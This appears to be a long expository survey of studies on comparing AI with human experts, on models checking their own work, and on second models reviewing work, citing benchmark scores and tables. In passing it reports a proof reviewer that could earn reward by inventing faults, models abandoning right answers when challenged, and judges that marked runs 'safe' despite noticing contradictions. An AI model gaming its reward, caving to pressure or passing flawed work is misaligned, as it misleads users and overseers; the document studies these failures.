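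Teams can find more errors than individuals, as Panko's groups of spreadsheet inspectors did. A user can treat repeated runs of one model as a rough team. In the statistics contest, 12 of the 17 working programs avoided wild errors, so on each dataset the median of the 17 estimates would have fallen within the range of those 12, however far off the other five were. The median would probably have been worse than the best expert's estimate, but it would have avoided the wild errors that most worried Perrett and colleagues.

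### How the choice of tasks tilts the result

Some developers build benchmarks from questions that current models get wrong. This keeps the benchmark useful for measuring progress, but it exaggerates people's lead over models. Suppose a model and an expert each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If a benchmark keeps only the 100 questions the model missed, the model will score about 0% and the expert about 90%, although they were equally accurate on the full set.

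Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, went through this kind of filter. Perrett and colleagues cite scores of 10% for frontier models and 90% for human experts. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The original gap reflected both the models' real weaknesses and how the makers chose the questions, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

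Chandra and colleagues kept problems even if agents could solve them. That may be one reason the scores were higher than on some other physics benchmarks, even though the researchers thought their problems were harder on average. If half of the 50 problems had been like the one no agent solved, Astra might have scored around 50% without being any worse at physics.

The opposite bias arises when a model's training data included the test. Perrett and colleagues chose the 2016 contest partly because the entrants' programs were not public, but Dorie and colleagues had published the code that generates the data and a paper that named the best methods. One of these was BART, which fits many small decision trees and adds up their predictions. None of the model's 20 programs used BART, so if the paper was in the training data, the model did not benefit much from it.

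It is sometimes unclear whether prior exposure is unfair. Astra solved 46 physics problems without web search, and Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the research literature. A model that remembers a formula deserves the same credit as an expert who does, but remembering the answer to the test question would be an unfair advantage. The physicists tried to prevent that by using unpublished problems, though they could not rule out leaks through the AI tools that some experts had used.

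### When the reference answer is wrong

Errors in the reference answers matter most for the best models. If three of the experts' original physics solutions had been wrong and nobody had rechecked them, Astra would have scored 46 out of 50 instead of 49. Its apparent error rate would have been 8% instead of 2%, and three of its four apparent errors would have been the experts'. A model that got half of the problems wrong would hardly have been affected.

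Faulty reference answers are also common enough in other benchmarks to change the conclusions drawn from them. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, had to discard almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks.

A reference answer can also be one of several reasonable answers. In the puzzle study by LeGris and colleagues, 1.7% of the human errors that the method could reproduce followed a different but arguably valid rule that fitted every example. The scorers marked these answers wrong because the rule gave a different result from the reference answer on the new grid.

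Corrections also need checking. In an appendix, Perrett and colleagues print what they call the correct code for a formula that the model got wrong. Their code also appears to be wrong, because it uses the outcomes of treated people in a term that requires the outcomes of untreated people. This does not affect their results, because they scored every program against the known true effects. If they had used that code as the reference answer, a correct program could have failed.

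### When experts disagree

Some kinds of work have no agreed list of errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured agreement between people who mark errors in translations, using a score called F1. F1 is twice the number of matching marks divided by the number of marks the two annotators made in total. If two annotators mark ten errors each and five of the marks match, F1 is 0.5.

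On a set of German and English translations from Chinese and English, two people's marks had an F1 of only 0.51, even though any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match. The four models in the study agreed with people less often, but the gap was modest for serious errors:

| What the annotators marked | F1 between two people | F1 between a model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
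| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

If one annotator's marks served as the reference answer, a second professional would appear to miss or invent about half of the errors. A model's F1 of 0.44 is close to the level that people reach with one another, though well below a perfect score of 1. On punctuation, the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another, so disagreement among experts cannot explain the whole gap.

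Low agreement between annotators means that a translator's error rate, human or machine, depends heavily on who marks the errors. Annotators can disagree without being careless, because one may treat an awkward phrase as an error while another accepts it as a matter of style.

The graders in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. Disagreement of this size pulls win rates towards 50%, because graders sometimes pick the worse work. Suppose there are no ties and each grader independently picks the better work 82% of the time, which would produce 71% agreement. A model whose work was really better on 80% of tasks would then win only about 69% of comparisons. Using more graders per task would reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not the effect of a preference they all share, such as a liking for attractive formatting.

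### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers could rerun the statistics contest on fairer terms, because the code that generates the data is public. They would create new datasets that neither side could have seen, recruit statisticians who do this work in practice, report each one's experience, and pay them enough to take care. The people and the model would get the same instructions, practice data and software, and both could run and revise their programs before submitting them.

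A model works in minutes and a statistician in days, so equal time limits would make little sense. It would be more useful to let each side finish in its own time and report the time and cost along with the errors. The researchers should count programs that do not run as failures on both sides, and publish the full range of results so that readers can compare the model with an average, a poor or an excellent statistician.

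For tasks without a known true answer, independent experts should check the answers on which the model and the reference disagree, without knowing which of the two gave each answer. They should also check a random sample of the answers on which the two agree, since checking only the disagreements would miss errors that both made. If the experts still disagree with each other, the report should give their rate of agreement next to the scores.

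Hiring enough people would probably be the main expense. If 5% of experts' programs and 15% of the model's fail badly, the researchers would need about 140 programs from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Perrett and colleagues had 20 programs from the model and nine from the original expert teams.

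## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

In influential experiments from 2023, models became less accurate when they checked their own reasoning. In newer studies, checking often helps, mainly on tasks where a right answer is easy to recognise.

### Four procedures and how to score them

The simplest procedure is to send the model a follow-up message. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested this on school maths problems with a message that begins "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors." The rest of the message repeats the question, the solution and the answer, and includes an instruction to check each step.

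Suppose the reference answer is 18. If the model changes its answer from 20 to 18, the scorer records a repair. If the model changes it from 18 to 20, the scorer records damage. If the model changes it from 20 to 16, the scorer records no change, because both answers are wrong.

In the second procedure, the model writes a critique of its answer and then answers the question again with the critique in its context. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, repeats these two steps several times.

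Chain-of-Verification uses specific questions instead of an open-ended critique. If a draft names the architect of a bridge and the year it opened, the model generates the questions "Who designed the bridge?" and "When did it open?", answers them, and corrects the draft to match its answers.

The fourth procedure is a majority vote over several answers, with no checking. It is a useful comparison because a critique and a revision take two extra calls to the model, which could instead produce two more answers to vote on.

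Zhang reports that one open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, initially got 1,049 of 1,319 school maths problems right. When it revised its answers, it corrected 130 of the 270 wrong ones (48%) but got 44 of the 1,049 right ones wrong (4%). Its accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points.

### How the early gains disappeared

*Self-Refine* reported better results on a wide range of tasks, and other papers reported that similar methods improved models' reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains came from the design of the experiments.

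In two of the earlier studies, the researchers used the reference answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it revised only wrong answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose this way from 75.8% to 89.7% in up to two rounds. But each question has five options, so a model that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds and score about 88%.

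Without the reference answers, accuracy fell:

| Model and questions | First answer | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

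GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered 200 questions from each set, so a change of one percentage point is two questions. The larger falls are too big to be chance. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the check on GPT-4 Turbo, and its accuracy ended below its starting level with all three.

Self-Refine reported that revision raised the model's score from 44 to 67 on a writing task where the text had to meet set requirements. But the instructions for the revision described the task more fully than the instructions for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better instruction for the first draft, the model scored 82 before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.

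Voting worked much better than self-checks. Taking the majority of three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the school maths problems from 77% to 82.5%, and taking the majority of nine raised it to 88%. One round of critique and revision uses as many calls as voting over three answers, but a slightly later version of the same model scored 75% with it.

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when the model gets reliable feedback from outside or when its developers have trained it extensively for the purpose.

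### When an unaided check helps

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger benefits. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, tests correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six sets for which its results are reported, and Chain-of-Verification raised it on six of seven. A third method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points on five of six sets when it ran without its outside tools.

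The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 19% to 41%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a starting score of 19% suggests that many first answers were incomplete or in the wrong format. A second attempt could fix those faults without any better understanding of the science. On school maths problems, telling the models to reason step by step from the start raised accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as Self-Refine or Chain-of-Verification did.

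Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks that differ in how easy it is to check an answer. One was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The right values can be very hard to find, but anyone can test a proposed set by substituting it into the conditions. Another was BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The repair and damage rates here follow from the outcomes they report:

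| Model | SAT: first accuracy | SAT: repair rate | SAT: damage rate | BBEH: first accuracy | BBEH: repair rate | BBEH: damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 1% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 1% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | under 1% |

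(The BBEH columns cover only questions without multiple-choice options.)

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. On BBEH, they corrected less than a quarter of their errors, and three of them changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy on BBEH still rose, because most of those three models' first answers were wrong and they had few right answers to lose.

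Within BBEH, checking helped the models more on types of problem that two AI judges rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). On problems that were neither easy to verify nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film, checking tended to leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

A model can score higher after checking its work without having found its mistakes. On a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first and 13.5% right after revision. After revision, it was right on only 23% of the questions it had first got right, and on 12% of those it had first got wrong. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the revision mostly replaced one guess with another.

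Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school maths, and for 9 of 26 on questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations.

The small model that gained 25.5 points on maths problems in Zhang's study was Llama-3.1-8B. Its low starting score is suspicious, because GPT-3.5 had solved 76% of the same problems in 2023. Some of Llama's first answers may have been incomplete or hard for the scoring program to read. Another model in the study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, ran out of reasoning tokens on about half of the problems before it had finished. Completing an unfinished answer on a second attempt can look like correcting a mistake.

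Zhang also tried revising only selected answers. A small program used signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to predict whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while selective revision raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder on the causal questions, revising everything raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but selective revision left it at 56% because the program blocked the useful revisions. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not show that the program was tested on different questions from those used to tune it.

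### Do stronger models make harder errors?

Li had three models each attempt 500 of the more complex problems from a school maths benchmark. Li reports that the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, and calls this the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox".

| Model | First accuracy | Errors repaired in one check | Errors repaired in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
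| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 90 of 148 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 114 of 168 (68%) |

The result for one check is weak evidence, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors. If all three models had the same repair rate, a gap this large between DeepSeek and the other two would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap after three rounds is far too large to be due to chance, so DeepSeek's errors were harder to correct.

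Li attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly wrong calculations, which are easy to fix on a second look, while DeepSeek's were mostly misread problems and faulty reasoning. But the models classified their own errors, and nobody checked the labels. The percentages given for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) don't fit a total of 30 errors but would fit 9, 18 or 27, so some of its errors apparently went unlabelled.

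A simpler explanation is that the models failed on different problems. A model that solves 94% of a set fails mainly on the hardest problems, while a weaker model also fails on many easy ones. Comparing repair rates on the problems that all three models got wrong would help distinguish between the two explanations, but Li does not report this.

Faulty reference answers could also contribute to DeepSeek's low repair rate. If ten of the 500 reference answers (2%) were wrong and DeepSeek had solved those problems correctly, it would have made only 20 real errors. Its repair rate would then be 25% after one check, close to the other models' rates, but still only 30% after three rounds, so faulty answers cannot be the whole explanation.

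In other experiments, stronger models sometimes repaired a larger share of their errors than weaker ones. In Stav and colleagues' SAT results, the repair rate mostly rose with the model's initial accuracy, from 50% for the weakest model to 100% for the strongest, although the strongest had only a few errors to fix. By contrast, the strongest model had the lowest repair rate on BBEH, as Li would predict. In Zhang's maths results, the reasoning model that started at 80% accuracy repaired 48% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 17%, repaired 35%.

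The difference between SAT and BBEH suggests that the benefit of checking depends on whether the model can recognise its remaining errors. Substituting values into a formula exposes a wrong answer no matter how hard the formula was to solve. A model that has misunderstood a problem may well misunderstand it in the same way when it checks its answer.

### Errors that models miss only in their own output

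Models may also overlook errors that they can recognise. For *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui placed the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model.

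Models might not be able to catch 64.5% of the errors they make in practice, because planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may have been unable to recognize the rest, or may have missed them for some other reason.

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue, the blind spot shrank by 89%. Adding "But" or "However" helped less. Every test item contained an error, so the experiment cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

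The likely cause is the text that developers use to train models to follow instructions. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in several collections of example answers. In collections without long reasoning, the typical example contained none, presumably because people prefer polished answers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though two of the three tests were about maths and almost none of the training examples were.

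If a model overlooks errors because they appear in its own reply, a user might catch more of them by pasting the work into a new conversation for separate review.

### Training models to check

Fixing a known error is often easier than noticing one. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one reasoning step at a time, look for the first wrong step and start again from the step before it. This improved results by 20% to 40% when the models were told, based on reference answers, which solutions were wrong. When the models had to judge their own solutions, the gain was smaller, and some older methods made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

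Developers can train models to correct their own work better with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model on two successive attempts at each problem. Rewarding only the second answer can teach the model to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

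Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict. They then compared these models with others trained in the usual way, to solve the problems:

| Size of model (parameters) | Maths accuracy: trained to solve | Maths accuracy: trained to judge | Judging accuracy: before training | Judging accuracy: trained to solve | Judging accuracy: trained to judge |
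|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens. The largest used about a quarter as many per problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model correspondingly better at checking. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest judged almost as well after learning to solve as after learning to judge. All three are much smaller than frontier models, so the gap in judging ability might not exist at that scale.

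### Why reasoning models gain less from a follow-up

Reasoning models do much of their checking before the user sees an answer. They had little or no blind spot on Tsui's tests. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in such models' chains of thought. Qwen3-4B, a small model, noticed and recovered from 43% of the errors in school maths problems and 82% of those in harder problems.

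Models from another family, R1, openly corrected fewer than 6% of the planted errors in school maths. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left the error in their written reasoning but still gave the right final answer. Someone reading that reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the error.

After this kind of recovery, fewer errors remain for a follow-up to correct. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only about one percentage point on each part of BBEH. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong maths answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, although its limited token allowance makes that result hard to interpret. Tie and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tasks.

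High initial accuracy also limits the gain, as the break-even rule implies. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the exact repair and damage rates reported in them may no longer apply.

### Revision driven by a solver

A program can sometimes report errors to the model. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models solve logic puzzles, planning problems and similar tasks by writing programs in a language called Answer Set Programming. The programmer states the rules a solution must obey, and a separate program, the solver, searches for solutions.

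The model writes a program, the solver runs it, and the model receives the output, which may be an error message, a solution or a report that no solution exists. The model can rewrite the program and have the solver run it again until the model accepts a result or reaches the maximum number of revisions.

Ishay and Lee measured the effect of the revisions by removing them. Average accuracy fell from 78.0% to 54.6%. Models that answered directly, without writing a program for a solver, averaged 51.3%, so revising the program accounted for 23.4 of the 26.7 percentage points gained over direct answers.

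The faults in the final programs show which errors the feedback helped with. These counts cover four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles:

| Fault in the final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of the language and does not run | 360 | 18 |
| Takes too long | 17 | 9 |
| Finds no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Finds a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed 95% of the first kind of fault, for which the solver gives an error message. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong solution did not fall. The models may have fixed some of these, while other programs gave wrong solutions once they could run. A solver can only find solutions to the rules it receives, so if the model mistranslates the puzzle, the solver will solve the wrong one.

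The model also had to decide when to stop, and it sometimes accepted a wrong result. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five models without built-in reasoning. Revision could also lower accuracy. On one set of logic problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 97.5% without revisions and 93.8% with them.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the solver's messages, because models that could revise also got an average of 2.2 extra attempts. A fuller experiment would include models that wrote several fresh programs and models that revised without seeing the solver's output. The steep fall in faults that produce error messages suggests that the messages mattered, but fresh attempts would have removed some of those faults too.

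### Checking or giving in

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may check its answer, or it may treat the question as a hint that the answer is wrong and change it. Some models change answers too readily. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find the right words, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

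The wording of a request to check an answer affects how often models abandon right answers. Zhang gave 11 models the same yes-or-no questions and initial answers with five different follow-ups. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. When the instructions pushed harder for a change, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones rose by even more. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites another study in which the prompt itself biased models into abandoning right answers.

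The repair rate alone doesn't show whether a model is checking its answers or just giving in when challenged. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives in repairs every error but also spoils every right answer. A model that changed its answers without regard to whether they were right would have equal repair and damage rates, so a model that is checking should have a repair rate higher than its damage rate.

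By that test, the models in Zhang's study could partly tell which of their answers were wrong, and were not changing answers just because they were asked to revise. Llama-3.1-70B changed 35% of its wrong answers to yes-or-no questions and 5% of its right ones. Olmo-3.1-32B changed 21% of its wrong answers and 1.4% of its right ones.

Only Olmo became more accurate. Llama was about six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it had started with 89% of its answers right, slightly above its break-even accuracy of 87%, so it lost 159 right answers and gained 122. A user who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude that the model had given in to pressure.

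## Experiments in which a second model reviews the work

If models overlook errors because the errors are in their own replies, one remedy is to have a model that didn't write the work review it. Researchers have tested such reviewers on code, proofs, scientific papers and hospital records. The share of planted errors that reviewers caught ranged from less than one in five to nearly all.

### What the reviewer gets to see

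A reviewer model receives the task, the finished work and an instruction to look for errors. Developers can also give it the writer's sources, a log of the writer's actions or the writer's chain of thought. Some reviewers return only a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", while others have to name each error and say where it is. Identifying the errors is more informative than a verdict alone, because a reviewer can reject a faulty paper for a bad reason. The FLAWS benchmark (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate errors. It contains 713 pairs, each with a research paper and an error that undermines one of the paper's key claims.

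To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are. They can plant errors in correct work, or collect work in which someone later found a genuine error. Planting gives them an exact list of errors and a clean copy for measuring false alarms, but planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones writers make.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that used a simulated hospital record system to look up test results and propose orders. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, with one error per copy, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a missing laboratory check. Six open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters then judged every run separately. The main measure, discrimination, is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

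These are averages for the six judges when their instructions told them to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | False alarm rate | Discrimination if the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination if it changed the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
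| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged correct runs as often as faulty ones overall, so their verdicts were useless for telling the two apart. They did flag 79% of the errors that could have caused death or permanent harm, which would have looked like a respectable catch rate in a test without correct runs. If an agent skips a laboratory check and gives the same answer anyway, a judge that sees only the answer can't distinguish the faulty run from a correct one.

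A good final answer can hide dangerous steps in more realistic cases too. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make day-by-day decisions on real hospital admissions. Among cardiology cases from one hospital, 55% of those that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis included an earlier decision by the system that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

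Giving a reviewer more material does not always help. In Ghafouri's experiment, seeing the agent's reasoning made judges worse at detecting that the agent had misreported a clinical value, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong figure seem plausible. Some judges also identified an error but still gave a "safe" verdict. Of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, nine had explanations acknowledging that the reported value contradicted the record.

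### Real errors and invented ones

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of a specialised reviewer, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. Others rated models' critiques of this code, and OpenAI used the ratings for training. CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, compared with about 25% for people paid to review the code.

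Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. OpenAI could make it search for longer, more thorough critiques, which reported more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones.

Papers withdrawn by their authors are a good source of natural errors. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected such papers, mostly in maths and physics, whose authors had explained the error. They asked five models to list up to five critical problems in each of 245 papers. In separate runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each judged whether a list included the error the author had admitted. A model got credit only if both agreed that its list did.

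The best reviewer, o3, found the known error in 48% of papers, for about six cents per paper. It reported an average of 4.8 problems per paper, and both scorers considered about 30% of these to be real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 65% of the papers and found the known error in only 11%. When the researchers gave it the papers' source text instead of PDFs, it found the error in 24%, so part of its difficulty was reading the files.

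All of these models are from the first half of 2025, and current ones would surely do better. False alarms would still be hard to count, because a complaint that doesn't match the error the author admitted may be made up or may be a second real error that nobody had noticed.

False alarms also make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare. The best judge flagged only about 3% of correct runs, but Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, just 25% of that judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% of runs contained an error, 63% would be correct.

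### How much the strength of each model matters

To test whether a reviewer needs to be at least as capable as the writer, Zhou, Xu and colleagues varied the capability of each separately in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They used 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks. Some models answered the questions, and others judged whether each answer was right.

Errors by weak writers were easier to detect than errors by strong ones, so a reviewer could make up for much of a writer's weakness. When the same reviewer screened answers from the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.5%. For a team that can afford only one strong model, this supports having a cheap model write and the strong one review.

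Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers, but the advantage depended on how hard the problems were. In some cases a strong reviewer was hardly more useful than a weak one, because neither improved the results much. A strong answering model makes few errors, and these tend to be hard for any reviewer to recognise.

Ghafouri's judges show that a single score can hide what extra capability buys:

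| Judge | Parameters | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 87% | 13% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 89% | 5% | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 71% | 1% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 96% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 85% | 3% | 0.81 |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 78% | 3% | 0.73 |

(Discrimination differs slightly from the catch rate minus the false alarm rate shown here, because it counts a correct run once for every faulty copy.)

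The larger Qwen3 model caught about as many errors as the smaller one but raised far fewer false alarms. The larger gpt-oss model caught many more errors than the smaller one but also raised many more false alarms. Whether it is the better reviewer of the two depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless check.

MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, did worse than the original and failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses. Every other judge flagged all nine when given the whole run.

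The smallest judge caught 87% of the errors in runs that mostly came from much larger models. But Ghafouri planted those errors, so the result does not prove that a weak model can catch a strong model's own mistakes, which may be the ones that a weaker model would also make. A weak reviewer has the best chance when checking is much easier than solving, as in the earlier example of substituting values into a logical formula.

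### Another attempt or a review

In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Singhi, Bansal and colleagues compared using computation to review solutions with using it to generate more of them. A model either solved each problem many times and took a majority vote, or solved it fewer times and wrote out checks of each solution. Checking needed up to eight times as much computation to match the accuracy of voting, and even more to beat it. With ordinary amounts of computation, voting was usually the better choice.

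A review can beat voting alone when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard problem in 30% of its attempts, the same wrong answer in 40%, and various other wrong answers in the rest. A vote over many attempts will pick the common wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer then approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it would approve 27 with the right answer and 8 with the common wrong answer, so a vote among approved answers would pick the right one.

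This fails if the reviewer shares the misconception that made the wrong answer common. If it approved 80% of the wrong answers, 32 would remain and outnumber the 27 right ones in the vote.

Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Two proofs of the same theorem, or two versions of a legal brief, will almost never be identical, so the program can't count how many answers agree.

### Review loops for mathematical proofs

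Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a review loop for the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. They describe it in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). A model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. The same model, given a different prompt, reviews the proof and lists every error or gap it finds. Another step removes mistaken complaints from this list. The model then revises the proof and reviews it again.

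The loop accepts a proof only after it passes five reviews in a row, and abandons it if major errors persist through ten rounds. If each review independently had a 30% chance of passing a flawed proof, the proof would pass five in a row only 0.2% of the time. Repeated review protects less against a subtle flaw that the reviewer doesn't understand, because the reviewer may miss it every time.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each of three models. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite scores that the same models got when they wrote 32 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that looked best:

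| Model | Share of points with the best of 32 solutions | Problems solved with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

Extra attempts alone therefore cannot explain the improvement. But the loop also used different instructions and gave the model more room to work on each proof, so the comparison does not isolate the reviewer's effect. The test was also small, with only six problems.

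*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specifically for this kind of work. The company first trained a reviewer to score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list the proof's faults, using scores from human experts as the standard. But the reviewer could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the faults.

DeepSeek addressed this by training another reviewer to check whether the faults on the list were real, and including its verdict in the reward. The average quality of the first reviewer's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This comparison isolates the effect of the added check better than Huang and Yang's does. Its main limitation is that the same model checked the faults and rated the quality of the analyses, so part of the gain may reflect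 what that model tends to rate highly.

DeepSeek then used the reviewer to train a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. With a lot of computation, this model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, an amount of computation that few everyday tasks could justify.

### Flaws in reports of clinical trials

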